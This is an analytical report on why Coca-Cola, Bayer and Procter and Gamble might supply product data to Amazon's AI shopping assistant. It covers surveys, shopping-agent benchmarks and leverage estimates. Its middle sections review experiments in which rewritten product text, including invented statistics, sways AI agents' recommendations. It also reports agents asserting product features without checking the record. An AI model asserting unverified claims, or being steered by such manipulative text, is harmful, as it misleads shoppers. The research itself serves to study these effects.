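Surveys disagree widely on what share of consumers planned to use AI for shopping in the 2026 holiday season. In August, O'Bannon's *65% of Consumers Say They Will Use AI for Holiday Shopping* (2026) put it at about two thirds. KPRC AM 950's *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (2026) reported an October YouGov survey in which 34% of holiday shoppers planned to use AI for Black Friday and Cyber Monday, and 56% worried about outdated information. In November, Bank of America found that 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, as Sataua reported in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (2026).

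Money Talks News' *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season’s Secret Santa?* (2026) reports that 65% of shoppers were willing to take gift suggestions from AI, but only 23% were willing to let it pay. Most shoppers check an AI's recommendation before they buy, especially if the item is expensive or related to health, according to Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen's *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (2026). A Samsung Ads survey of 1,000 holiday shoppers, covered in Jarboe's *Shoppers Let AI Shop But Want The Final Say, Data Shows* (2026), also found that most want to review such purchases. Samsung Ads sells advertising, so it benefits if brands believe that shoppers can still change their minds during that review.

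None of these surveys counted what people bought. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) came closer to measuring purchases by tracking members of a consumer panel from their conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and three other assistants to the websites of twenty large retailers. Iannelli and Ai looked at shoppers who had not visited a store in the past week and then received an answer naming a specific product there. For every 100 such answers, about two shoppers opened the named product's page within a day, compared with 0.02 in comparable earlier weeks. On days when these shoppers opened any product page at the store, 44% saw a product from their own answer, while 1.5% saw one from a similar answer given to someone else.

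An assistant's choice of product therefore seems to influence where people go, although about 98% of answers led to no visit to the product. Both researchers work at Scrunch AI, which sells tools for tracking how brands appear in AI answers, so they have an interest in showing that the answers matter, but they found much the same pattern in a separate five-month period. They measured visits, not purchases, and did not study Amazon's own assistant, whose users are already on Amazon.

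### Fewer false statements, returns and corrections

By supplying an accurate ingredient list, a manufacturer could prevent an assistant from giving shoppers wrong information about allergens. If the assistant wrongly says that the honey oat bars contain almonds, the manufacturer may lose a sale. If it wrongly says that they don't, a shopper with an allergy may be harmed, and the manufacturer may be blamed because its name is on the box.

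Tests suggest that problems with product facts are a common reason shopping agents fail. *ShoppingBench* (2025) examined 60 failed attempts by an agent running on GPT-4.1 and found that missing or mismatched product attributes were the largest cause. *AgenticShop* (2026) describes agents that misread a product's attributes or took the price of a different product shown nearby. A feed would help with the attributes, because the agent would not have to pick them out of a crowded web page.

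A manufacturer's data feed would not help when a shopping agent answers without opening the product record. *Shopping Companion* (2026) analyses 69 failed attempts. In 27 of them, the agent claimed features such as "pet-safe" without confirming them on the product's page, usually guessing from the product's title. To prevent such errors, Amazon would have to make its assistant check the record before answering, which a manufacturer cannot do.

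Accurate data also has a drawback for the manufacturer. An assistant with a complete record can tell shoppers that the bars are free of nuts, but it can just as easily tell them how much sugar the bars contain.

Shoppers who know what to expect from a product should be less likely to return it. This matters more for a water filter that may not fit the shopper's coffee machine than for a box of oat bars, which few people would return. Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested the idea at DoorDash, an American delivery company. Their AI system filled in missing product facts from shops' catalogues, syndicated records and the web. For five weeks, DoorDash showed the added facts to a randomly chosen 90% of its traffic and the old pages to the rest. Missing or incorrect items fell by 1.08%, and the rate at which shoppers completed a purchase rose by 0.48%.

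These improvements are small, but they add up on a large platform. In the experiments by Fang and colleagues, generative AI raised sales in most uses, and return rates and customer ratings did not get worse. That is reassuring about AI-written text, but it does not show that such text reduces returns. How much a manufacturer would save from fewer returns also depends on whether it or the retailer pays for them.

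Supplying data to Amazon could plausibly reduce a manufacturer's work, but there is little evidence that it does. Suppose the maker of the oat bars sells 40 products through 25 online shops and so has 1,000 listings to keep correct. If Amazon also shows the products of those other shops, one update to Amazon could correct all of Amazon's copies, but not the shops' own pages. A manufacturer that already uses a feed syndicator may save almost no work, and if Amazon wants facts in a new format, the manufacturer's work will increase at first. *CatalogAgent* (2026) describes filling in missing attributes as a way to simplify sellers' listing work but does not measure the time saved. Kumar and colleagues call manual work infeasible for large, fast-growing catalogues, but they are referring to the platform's work.

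### Do more facts raise sales?

Facts can help a product qualify for a recommendation. If a shopper asks for oat bars with fewer than 150 calories and the assistant can't find the calorie count for one brand, it may leave that brand out, even if its bars would have suited the shopper. A well-written description solves this only if it includes the calorie count.

The best evidence that product data raises sales comes from Lazada, Alibaba's online marketplace in Southeast Asia. *AutoPKG* (Hongwimol, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts attributes from sellers' text and pictures and stores them in a product graph. The system filled gaps on about 110 million items, raising the share of attributes filled in from 46% to 70%. In randomised tests, the value of sales rose by 5.32% when Lazada used the new attributes in search and by 7.89% when it used them in recommendations.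 Using them in the filters shoppers click produced no detectable change.

Nobody made the products sound more attractive in these tests, so the gains probably came from matching shoppers with suitable items. But Lazada measured its total sales, and some brands may have lost sales while the total grew. Lazada and DoorDash also extracted the facts without asking manufacturers for anything. A manufacturer's feed would add to these gains only if it supplied facts the platform could not extract or corrected facts it had extracted wrongly.

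The shoppers at Lazada and DoorDash were people, and the closest test of how AI agents respond to a missing fact is in *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026). The researchers offered agents two products, one from a source the model favoured, and left out the price. The agents chose the favoured source's product 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both products, that share fell by 2.8 to 28.3 percentage points. They concluded that the agents had been relying on preconceptions about the source to make up for the missing price.

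If an assistant already favours a famous brand, complete data on every product would weaken that advantage, and a little-known rival would have more to gain.

### Does wording change what an AI recommends?

Researchers have run many more experiments on wording. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) named the field generative engine optimisation, which means rewriting content so that AI answers feature it more prominently. They gave a language model five web pages to answer a question from, rewrote one page and measured the share of the answer that drew on it, giving more weight to words near the beginning. Adding quotations raised the average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 41%.

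Marketers often quote this as a promise of 40% more visibility. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, points out that the page was already among the five that the model had to use, so the experiment could not show whether an AI would find the page on the web or whether anyone would buy something. Martinez reviewed 45 studies and found no technique that consistently affected, across platforms and over time, whether AI systems find a page or what users do afterwards.

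*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such rewrites on products from Amazon by giving a model ten product descriptions and asking it to recommend the best five. A general improvement of the text moved a product up 0.18 places on average, while putting its description first in the list moved it up 2.77 places. Across all subjects tested, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant gain, and with a second model none did.

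The most detailed experiment on shopping is by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. They built an imitation online shop that showed an AI agent eight products in two rows of four, with listings taken from Amazon. For each of eight categories, including toothpaste and toilet paper, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. Because the changes were random, they could measure how each one affected how often the agent chose a product.

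They summarised the results with a conditional logit model, in which each feature of a listing multiplies the product's odds of being chosen. With Claude Sonnet 4, the estimate for the top row is 1.224, so moving up from the bottom row multiplies the odds by e^1.224, or 3.4. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these by 3.4 gives odds of 3.4 to 9, or a chance of about 27%. The table applies the same calculation to other changes.

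| Change to a product that the agent chose 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top, same column | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Add the shop's "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Raise the average rating by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Cut the price by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

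Sending Amazon an ingredient list does not change a product's position, badge, ratings or price. The shop decides the position and awards the badge, customers give the ratings, and the seller sets the price.

Allouah and colleagues separately tested the effect of rewriting product descriptions. They chose one product in each category and gave another AI model the product's list of features and its rivals' market shares. The model then rewrote the description to appeal to the shopping agent, with instructions not to invent features. The agent shopped 200 times with each version. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the combinations of category and model showed no significant change, while a phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini.

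The rewriting model had the feature list, so it could add true facts that the old description left out. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from added facts and how much from new wording.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) isolated the effect of wording more cleanly in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They offered a model two matched products, added one sentence to the first and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o nearly always picked the product with the extra sentence, whether the sentence was neutral or called the product a best-seller with over 10,000 customers. But the neutral sentence offset a price increase of only about 2%, while the best-seller claim offset about 13%, or roughly $3 and $17 on $130 headphones. For Claude Sonnet, the best-seller claim offset less than 2%.

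The newest experiment, reported in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used much more recent models. The researchers published web pages for 80 fictional brands, each with six products that had the same specifications and almost the same price. One product had a plain description, and the other five had descriptions rewritten by different methods. The researchers asked ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 and Grok to rank the products. If the text made no difference, each product would come first about 17% of the time.

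| Version of the text | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 2.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 44.9% |
| Rewritten by CORE, the most successful method | 76.3% | 66.3% | 67.5% | 2.6% |

Each figure is the share of brands for which that version came first. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which read the text directly instead of visiting the pages, gave the opposite result. A manufacturer that rewrote all its descriptions to suit ChatGPT could therefore do worse with other models.

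The large numbers are a poor guide to what a manufacturer could achieve. CORE, one of the five methods, repeatedly revises its text in response to rankings, including some from ChatGPT itself, and three of the paper's authors helped develop it. The researchers also rewrote the customer reviews, which no honest manufacturer could do. Another method adds statistics, and all 80 of its descriptions contained numbers that the specifications did not support, such as an invented improvement in heat retention.

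Since the specifications were identical, Kong and colleagues' results are about wording alone. They show that text that adds no true information can sway recent AI systems, but they don't show what would happen if one product had a fact that the others lacked. The requests in all three shopping experiments were also general. Allouah and colleagues told the agent that the shopper had no particular requirements, Buecheler and colleagues said only that a customer wanted to buy headphones or a coffee machine, and Kong and colleagues asked for the best product in a category. Wording can matter most when the shopper has asked for nothing specific. For someone who must avoid tree nuts, the allergen entry should decide the choice, regardless of any best-seller claim.

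### What happens when every brand supplies data?

Suppose four brands make oat bars. A, B and C are nut-free, and D contains almonds. An assistant receives 100 requests for nut-free bars. Without allergen data, it recommends all four brands equally often. Once it has data confirming that at least one brand is nut-free, it recommends only confirmed brands.

| Who supplies allergen data | A | B | C | D | Shoppers sent to bars with nuts |
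|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Only A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four brands | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Brand A gains 75 recommendations while it is the only brand supplying data, but only about eight once the others supply theirs. Those eight come from D, whose bars were never suitable. If all four brands were free of nuts, A would end up with its original 25 recommendations. Shoppers benefit either way, because the assistant no longer has to guess which bars are suitable.

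D has no commercial reason to supply this fact for these requests, but it has a strong reason to avoid harming someone. A might join before its rivals to gain the early advantage, and B and C might follow because they fear receiving no recommendations.

Puerto and colleagues observed this kind of decline in the gains from rewriting. They applied the same rewriting method to between one and all ten of the competing products, and the average gain for each user of the method shrank towards zero as more products used it. Some of the decline is built into the measure, since one product can move up a ranking only if another moves down. Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment had the same property. Martinez notes that, with one method, the page that started fifth increased its share of the answer by 115%, while the page that started first lost 30% of its share.

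The rises at Lazada and DoorDash suggest that better data can also increase total sales. A shopper who cannot tell whether any of the bars are safe may buy none of them, but may buy a box if better data helps them identify a safe one. The brands together could therefore still gain something after their advantages over one another have disappeared, though probably much less than the first brand gained on its own.

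### How could a manufacturer test this?

A manufacturer can't conclude that supplying data to Amazon raised its sales just because they rose afterward, since a price cut, a new advertisement or a change to the assistant could have caused the increase. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, Allouah and colleagues found that the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row of the page to favoring those in the top row, and that market shares changed substantially.

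A randomised test avoids this problem. Suppose a manufacturer has 200 product ranges, each containing all the varieties and sizes of one product. It sorts them into 100 pairs with similar sales and prices, and tosses a coin to choose one range from each pair. For twelve weeks it sends Amazon full data on the chosen ranges and leaves the listings for the others as they are. A change to the assistant should affect both groups.

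A manufacturer testing the effect of supplying data should randomise which whole ranges get full data, because its own products compete with each other. If its honey bars had full data and its almond bars did not, the assistant might recommend honey bars to shoppers who would otherwise have bought almond bars. The honey bars would appear to gain, even though the company had sold no more boxes overall. The manufacturer should still supply allergens and safety warnings for every range, since no test justifies leaving those out.

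To separate the effect of added facts from the effect of persuasive wording, the manufacturer must leave its titles and descriptions unchanged during the test. If it also wants to know whether new wording helps, it needs four groups of product ranges: one with the extra facts, one with the new wording, one with both and one with neither.

It would then have to measure each possible gain separately:

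- For false statements, it can ask the assistant the same questions about every range several times and check the answers against the pack. *ShoppingComp* (2025) has a suitable standard, under which an answer fails if any stated feature or number is wrong, even if the recommended product does meet the shopper's need.
- For recommendations, it can ask general and specific shopping questions that don't name the brand, and count how often its products appear.
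- For sales, it needs totals from all shops. Iannelli and Ai found that 89% of store visits after a recommendation showed no sign of the assistant's link, so counting clicks from AI systems would miss most of the effect. Counting only Amazon's sales would have the opposite fault, because a shopper who moved from Walmart to Amazon would look like a new customer.
- For returns and upkeep, it needs the number of returns and complaints per thousand items sold, and the hours that staff spend on each group's listings.

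Invented results for three of these show what the manufacturer could learn from 100 pairs.

| Outcome | With full data | Without | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a false statement | 6% | 12% | −6 points | −8 to −4 |
| Growth in sales | 6% | 4% | +2 points | −0.9 to +4.9 |
| Returns per 1,000 items | 19 | 20 | −1 | −2.6 to +0.6 |

The interval for sales is wide because sales vary for many other reasons. If the differences between paired ranges have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 15/√100, or 1.5 points, and the interval extends about 3 points on either side of the result. The manufacturer could be confident that the assistant had become more accurate, but not that sales had increased.

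A manufacturer would need about (2.8 × 15 / 2)², or 441, pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points. It would need more than 7,600 to detect a gain as small as DoorDash's 0.48%, and hardly any manufacturer has that many ranges. Amazon could detect such an effect far more easily by showing different versions of a page to millions of shoppers. A manufacturer might therefore ask Amazon to run that experiment and share the results in return for the data.

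If few rivals are supplying data when the manufacturer runs the test, it will measure the advantage of being early. The manufacturer would have to repeat the test after those rivals had started supplying data to find out how much of that advantage was left.

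## How do the reasons differ for Coca-Cola, Bayer and Procter and Gamble?

How much a company would gain from better product data depends on what it sells and which shops sell it. Most shoppers know what a cola is, but fewer know whether a stomach remedy contains aspirin or which razor a cartridge fits. Coca-Cola and Bayer have reportedly agreed to supply data, and Procter and Gamble has reportedly discussed a trial, but none of them has explained its decision. The reasons below are therefore inferences from their annual reports and their executives' remarks about online sales and AI, unless marked as a company's own.

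### Coca-Cola: a drink people already know

Independent bottlers make and sell most of the drinks that carry Coca-Cola's name. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, an annual filing with US regulators, Coca-Cola sells them concentrates and syrups. The bottlers add water and, for some drinks, sweetener, then package the drinks and sell them to shops. The five largest bottlers accounted for 44% of worldwide volume. Restaurants and convenience stores also buy syrup and mix it with water in a dispenser when a customer orders.

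Amazon's share of Coca-Cola's sales is unknown, but a rough calculation suggests that it is small. Amazon and its supermarket chain Whole Foods took 8.1% of US spending on packaged goods such as food, drinks and detergent in the year to June 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon’s CPG gains strengthen its retail media advantage*. The United States accounts for 16% of Coca-Cola's volume. If Amazon sold 8.1% of that, its US sales would make up about 1.3% of Coca-Cola's worldwide volume. The real figure is probably lower, because the US volume includes drinks sold in restaurants, where Amazon has no role, though Amazon's sales in other countries would add something.

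Most people who want a Coca-Cola can ask for it by name, so the product data only has to identify the right version. For example, a shopper might want a cola without sugar or caffeine. Ordinary Coca-Cola contains both, and Diet Coke contains caffeine. Caffeine-free Diet Coke fits, but an assistant can find it only if its record lists it as both sugar-free and caffeine-free.

A wrong pack size causes a different kind of mistake. Suppose a shop charges $9 for twelve cans of 355 millilitres, which comes to $2.11 a litre. If the record wrongly lists 24 cans, an assistant will calculate $1.06 a litre and recommend the pack as a bargain. If the error is in a rival's record, Coca-Cola will look expensive and may lose the sale.

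Correct pack sizes also help shoppers find a cheaper cola. Coca-Cola warns investors in its filing that e-commerce may lower prices by making them easier to compare. In some markets it also competes with private-label drinks, which retailers sell under their own brands. A complete product graph would make these comparisons even easier, so Coca-Cola has reason to be wary of the project as well as reason to join it.

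Coca-Cola's recipes also vary by country. The main sweetener in its sugared drinks is high fructose corn syrup in the United States and ordinary sugar elsewhere. If Amazon's crawler merged an American page with a Mexican one because the names matched, the assistant could give the wrong answer to someone who avoids corn syrup. Coca-Cola could supply a separate record for each country, but it might need its bottlers' help to know which packs are on sale where. It is unlikely to give Amazon more recipe details than appear on the label, because it considers its drink formulas important trade secrets.

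Product data could matter more for Coca-Cola's other drinks than for its cola. Products under the Coca-Cola name, including Diet Coke and Coca-Cola Zero Sugar, make up 47% of the company's volume. It also owns Fairlife, a dairy brand, and Core Power, a protein drink. A shopper who asks for a high-protein, lactose-free drink may have no brand in mind, so the facts in the record could determine which drink the assistant suggests. For cola, the brand's fame may already influence the suggestion. In the experiment on missing prices, AI agents relied on preconceptions about a source when they lacked a fact.

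Consumers' health concerns are another plausible motive. In the filing, Coca-Cola lists worries about sugar, artificial sweeteners and processing among its business risks, and notes that shoppers want more openness about ingredients. It may therefore want an assistant to take the amount of sugar or the name of a sweetener from its own records instead of an old web page, though this is an inference. The assistant could still consult other sources on whether a sweetener is healthy.

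Coca-Cola comes closest to stating a reason when it tells investors that data analytics, automation and AI are changing how consumers discover and evaluate brands, and that it could lose sales if it adapts too slowly. This warning is weak evidence of a plan, because companies use the risk section of a filing to list almost anything that could go wrong. It does show that Coca-Cola had considered the issue before the Amazon document became public.

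In the same filing, Coca-Cola warns that building relationships with online retailers could damage its relationships with important customers that run physical shops, which gives it a reason to limit what it offers Amazon. Those customers would have little reason to object if Coca-Cola sent Amazon facts already printed on its cans, especially if it offered them the same data. Coca-Cola would find it much harder to defend giving Amazon early access to new products or promising to keep data from other retailers.

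Coca-Cola reportedly agreed to supply its data, most likely because doing so takes little effort. The company already has the facts on its labels, and it probably gains little directly from Amazon's sales of cola. But if many people start asking assistants what to drink, Coca-Cola will want its product data to be correct, even if people then buy the drinks elsewhere.

### Bayer: when a missing warning changes the answer

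Reports of the agreement do not show which part of Bayer is involved. Bayer's annual report for 2025 (Bayer, 2026) describes three divisions, which sell to very different customers.

| Division | What it sells | Where it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Crop Science | Seeds, weedkillers and other products for farms, plus some for home gardens | Wholesalers, retailers and farmers |
| Pharmaceuticals | Mainly prescription medicines, such as Xarelto for preventing blood clots | Wholesalers, pharmacies and hospitals |
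| Consumer Health | Non-prescription medicines and supplements, such as Aspirin, Aleve, Claritin and Alka-Seltzer | Pharmacies, supermarkets, online retailers and other shops |

Bayer's Consumer Health division is the most likely source of the data, because shoppers can buy its products online without a prescription. But Amazon also runs a pharmacy, and Crop Science sells products for home gardens, so either of the other divisions could also be the source.

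Brand names are a poor guide to what a medicine contains. Bayer's annual report lists Aspirin under both pain relief and colds, and Aspirin Cardio under heart disease. It lists Alka-Seltzer under both digestive complaints and colds. An assistant that has only the brand and the category could easily choose the wrong product.

Suppose a shopper writes that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and wants something for heartburn and a headache after a large dinner. The original Alka-Seltzer tablets sold in the United States seem ideal, since their label names this combination of symptoms. But each tablet also contains 325 milligrams of aspirin. The label warns of severe stomach bleeding and says that the risk is higher for people who take a blood thinner. In a product graph, the relevant facts could look like this:

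```
Alka-Seltzer Original -- relieves -->              heartburn with headache
Alka-Seltzer Original -- contains -->              aspirin
Alka-Seltzer Original -- bleeding warning for -->  people taking blood thinners
warfarin              -- kind of -->               blood thinner
```

With all four lines, a computer can connect the shopper's warfarin to the warning. The assistant should then advise her not to take the tablets unless a doctor or pharmacist agrees. Without the third line, nothing in the graph connects warfarin to the tablets, but the first line still matches her symptoms, so the assistant may recommend a product that could make her bleed.

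A good language model might still catch the problem if it detects the aspirin, because it has probably learned that aspirin and warfarin are a dangerous combination. But in the failed attempts that *Shopping Companion* analysed, agents often guessed a product's features from its title, and nothing in the name "Alka-Seltzer Original" suggests aspirin. If the second line were missing as well, even a model that opened the record would find no mention of aspirin.

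Amazon could also make the opposite mistake and attach the bleeding warning to the whole Alka-Seltzer brand, even though some Alka-Seltzer products contain no aspirin. The assistant would then turn shoppers away from those products, and Bayer would lose sales. The warning therefore has to be attached to the exact product. Linking each product to its ingredients would also let an assistant point out that someone with both Aspirin and Alka-Seltzer Original in their basket is buying the same drug twice.

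Amazon may not need Bayer's help. In the United States, a non-prescription medicine must carry a "Drug Facts" panel that lists its active ingredients, uses, warnings and directions in a fixed order. DailyMed, a free website run by the National Library of Medicine, publishes labels that companies submit to the FDA. Amazon could copy the Alka-Seltzer warning from there.

Bayer could still tell Amazon which label belongs to which pack, when a new label will replace an old one, and how products sold under the same name differ between countries. These records could help Amazon attach each warning to the right GTIN, and they would matter more in countries without a free public source like DailyMed. But Bayer cannot make the assistant use the warnings. Amazon would have to agree to show certain warnings in full or to send some questions to a pharmacist, and no outlet has reported such a term.

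Bayer may therefore want both to prevent harm and to avoid blame. A shopper in a pharmacy can ask the pharmacist about warfarin, but on Amazon she may ask the assistant instead. Bayer has long faced lawsuits over its products. A committee of its supervisory board discussed the US litigation over glyphosate, a weedkiller used in Roundup, at each of the committee's four meetings in 2025. Many plaintiffs say Bayer should have warned them of a cancer risk. Before approving any data feed, Bayer's lawyers would probably examine how an AI system might shorten or rephrase a warning.

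Bayer also has an ordinary commercial reason to seek more sales. Bayer (2026) told investors in March that weak markets in the United States and China had hurt Consumer Health during 2025. An assistant that can safely match a medicine to a symptom might recommend Bayer's products more often. But the annual report lists online retailers as only one of the division's several outlets, and Amazon's share of its sales is unknown.

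Bayer's public statements contain little evidence for one of these motives over another. Its annual report mentions AI as a way to improve the company's own processes, which is a separate matter from shopping assistants. Safety is the strongest reason for medicine data to be accurate, but it may not have been Bayer's reason for agreeing.

### Procter and Gamble: many products and one very large customer

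Procter and Gamble, or P&G, has said far more about AI shopping than Coca-Cola or Bayer. In October 2025, an analyst asked P&G's finance chief, Andre Schulten, about shopping agents. PYMNTS's *Procter & Gamble Says Its ‘Very Strong Price Ladders’ Serve All Consumer Cohorts* reported that he called such changes "all opportunity" and said companies must understand how agents find products and choose which ones to put in the basket. He also thought P&G was well placed because of its data systems and its work with retailers.

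By January 2026, improving how products appear on retailers' websites had become a top priority for P&G. The company had just come through what its executives called the softest quarter of its financial year. Schulten told analysts that the most urgent task was to make each main brand "show up as strong as possible on the landing page", according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). In February, P&G (2026) told investors that closer partnerships with retailers were critical, partly because of shopping agents and AI search. *Four Interventions*, part of P&G's 2026 annual report, describes these technologies as "fundamentally reshaping" how people discover, choose and buy its brands.

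P&G has given these reasons for improving product data and working more closely with retailers, but it has not said that they are its reasons for discussing the World Product Graph. That connection is an inference, though a much more direct one than for Coca-Cola or Bayer.

P&G's products make the inference more plausible. It sells many products in several versions, priced from basic to what it calls super-premium, and in a wide range of pack sizes. A detergent with four price tiers, three scents and five pack sizes would need 60 records for one country. Other products have to fit together, as a Gillette cartridge fits only some razors and an Oral-B brush head has to match the handle. P&G knows which parts fit together across its whole range, while a supermarket's page may show only the refill's name and price.

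A wrong answer about a razor cartridge usually leads to a return and an annoyed customer. But P&G also owns Vicks, which makes cold and flu medicines, so it shares some of Bayer's concerns about doses and warnings.

Retailers' own brands give P&G another reason to care what assistants recommend. EMARKETER's *P&G's revenue miss shows limits of CPG pricing power* cites a survey in which only 29% of consumers worldwide say they mainly buy branded detergents and household cleaners, while 42% buy branded and private-label products equally. Someone who asks for "a good detergent for cold washes" may be open to either a brand or a private label. P&G would want the assistant to have exact data on what Tide can do, but a record that makes the price difference clear could lead shoppers to the cheaper private label.

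#### How much does P&G sell through Amazon?

Walmart accounted for about 16% of P&G's sales in the year to June 2026, and no other customer accounted for more than 10% (P&G, *Form 10-K*, 2026). P&G does not report its sales to Amazon, but the 10% limit means they were at most about $8.7 billion of its $87.0 billion in net sales. E-commerce made up 20% of net sales.

| Customer or channel | Share of P&G's sales | Approximate amount |
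|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 16% | $13.9 billion |
| Amazon | Not disclosed, at most 10% | At most $8.7 billion |
| All e-commerce | 20% | $17.4 billion |
| Ten largest customers together | 43% | $37.4 billion |

The e-commerce row overlaps with the others because Walmart also sells online. P&G sells at least 1.6 times as much to Walmart as to Amazon, and at least half of its e-commerce sales appear to come from customers other than Amazon. However, independent sellers on Amazon's marketplace may buy P&G's products from distributors, and those purchases would not count as sales to Amazon.

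SmartScout's *Procter and Gamble Amazon Revenue and Market Position*, an undated page from a firm that sells data on Amazon's marketplace, estimates monthly US sales for 25 P&G brands. The estimates add up to about $283 million a month, or $3.4 billion a year. That is roughly 4% of P&G's total sales, which is below the 10% ceiling. The comparison is rough because prices in Amazon's shop are higher than the prices retailers pay P&G. The page's text also gives a total of only $35 million, which does not match its table.

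P&G may worry more about growth than about Amazon's current share. Its e-commerce sales rose by 12% in the year to June 2025, according to P&G (2025), but by only 6% the following year. Meanwhile, Amazon's share of US packaged-goods sales rose from 6.6% to 8.1% in two years, and Walmart's stayed near 21%, according to EMARKETER.

P&G may therefore be losing market share on Amazon, but the comparison can't prove it, because P&G's figure covers online shops worldwide. Analysts at Evercore ISI said it was, and lowered their rating of P&G's shares for that reason. They also said Amazon accounted for half of US growth in household and personal care products. These claims come from an undated summary, AllMind AI's *Evercore ISI downgrades Procter & Gamble as it loses market share on Amazon*, so they deserve less weight than P&G's own filings. If the analysts were right, winning back that market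 share would be an obvious motive for a trial.

#### Why might P&G prefer a trial?

P&G's systems may not be ready everywhere. In January 2026, its chief executive, Shailesh Jejurikar, described a large store of structured data and AI tools for improving how products appear in shops. He expected P&G to take 12 to 18 months, until between January and July 2027, to spread these evenly across the company, with some business units and regions moving faster. Before then, P&G could try the World Product Graph with brands whose records are already in good order.

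A trial would also help P&G learn how agents choose products, which Schulten had said companies must understand. P&G could run a paired test of its product ranges, but even a company of its size may have too few ranges in one country to detect a small rise in sales. It might therefore ask Amazon for a larger experiment as a condition of taking part.

P&G also has to consider Walmart, and it warns in its filing that its business could suffer if it cannot agree on terms with a major customer. A limited trial with Amazon is easier to explain to Walmart than a broad commitment, and easier to end. As with Coca-Cola, the difference between a trial and a commitment would matter most if Amazon wanted unpublished plans or exclusive data.

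P&G may also want something in return. Its annual report describes combining its own research on shoppers with retailers' customer data in multi-year partnerships. Amazon knows what people search for and what they buy instead, which P&G cannot learn from its own records. A trial would let P&G find out what Amazon is willing to share before committing its whole range. Amazon also announced in May 2026 that P&G was using its freight services to carry raw materials and finished goods, so a "CEO-level" meeting could have covered several subjects, with product data as only one of them.

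Without the terms, nobody outside the companies can rank their commitments. The word "trial" doesn't show that P&G is less interested than Coca-Cola or Bayer, because a trial that covered hundreds of products and an exchange of customer data could be a larger project than an agreement to send Amazon the label of every Coca-Cola can.

### How the three compare

P&G has the clearest commercial reason to improve its data on Amazon, Bayer has the strongest safety reason, and Coca-Cola probably has the least at stake in Amazon's own sales. In the table below, the Bayer column assumes the agreement covers non-prescription medicines. The only disclosed figures are P&G's customer shares, and the other entries are judgements based on what each company sells and where.

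| | Coca-Cola | Bayer | P&G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product complexity | Low for a single drink, but there are many variants, pack sizes and national recipes | High, because ingredients, doses and warnings differ within a brand | High, because of the number of versions and the refills that must fit |
| Cost of a wrong answer | Usually a lost sale, but more for someone who must avoid an ingredient | Possibly serious injury | Usually a return or a lost sale, but more for Vicks medicines |
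| Dependence on Amazon | Unknown, probably low | Unknown | At most 10% of sales |
| Dependence on rival retailers | High, mostly through bottlers | Probably high, through pharmacies and supermarkets | High, with about 16% of sales going to Walmart alone |

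## What leverage would Amazon gain over brands?

A company can weaken its position by supplying data to Amazon, even if it has good reasons to do so. Leverage is the power to get better terms because the other side would lose more without a deal. It can be estimated by comparing what each side would lose in a year if a brand's products left Amazon's shop. The numbers below are invented.

| | Oat-bar maker | Maker of a famous cola |
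|---|---|---|
| Brand's profit from sales on Amazon | $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Share it would recover through other shops | 50% | 90% |
| Brand's loss | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Amazon's profit from the brand | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Share Amazon would recover by selling other brands | 90% | 40% |
| Amazon's loss | $20,000 | $1,200,000 |

The oat-bar maker would lose 25 times as much as Amazon, so Amazon can press it for a lower wholesale price. The cola maker would lose slightly less than Amazon. Amazon might also lose other sales if customers went to Walmart for the cola and did the rest of their shopping there.

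The World Product Graph could increase these losses because it would cover products that Amazon does not sell. Today a brand that leaves Amazon can still sell elsewhere. If people began using Amazon's assistant to choose products they buy in other shops, a brand missing from its answers would lose sales in those shops too. If the share that the cola maker could recover fell from 90% to 70% as a result, its loss would triple to $3 million.

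### Who controls the answer?

A manufacturer that supplies the facts does not control how the assistant uses them. Amazon already has the final say over its product pages, and an assistant gives it more choices. The assistant could describe the honey oat bars as "free of nuts, with 140 calories" or as "free of nuts, but with more sugar than most". Both descriptions could be true and come from the manufacturer's own record. The position of products also matters, as Allouah and colleagues' experiment showed.

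If Amazon recommended a manufacturer's products less often, the manufacturer would struggle to find out why. Amazon might have updated its AI model, shoppers might have changed their habits, or Amazon might be punishing the company for refusing a price cut.

Two lawsuits allege that Amazon has used its control over what shoppers see to influence prices in other shops. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) summarises a motion in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says that, until 2019, Amazon's contracts banned sellers from offering discounts elsewhere. The FTC also says that since 2015 Amazon has disqualified offers from the Buy Box, the panel with the main purchase button, when it finds a lower price on another site. Amazon says its pricing rules are about customer trust.

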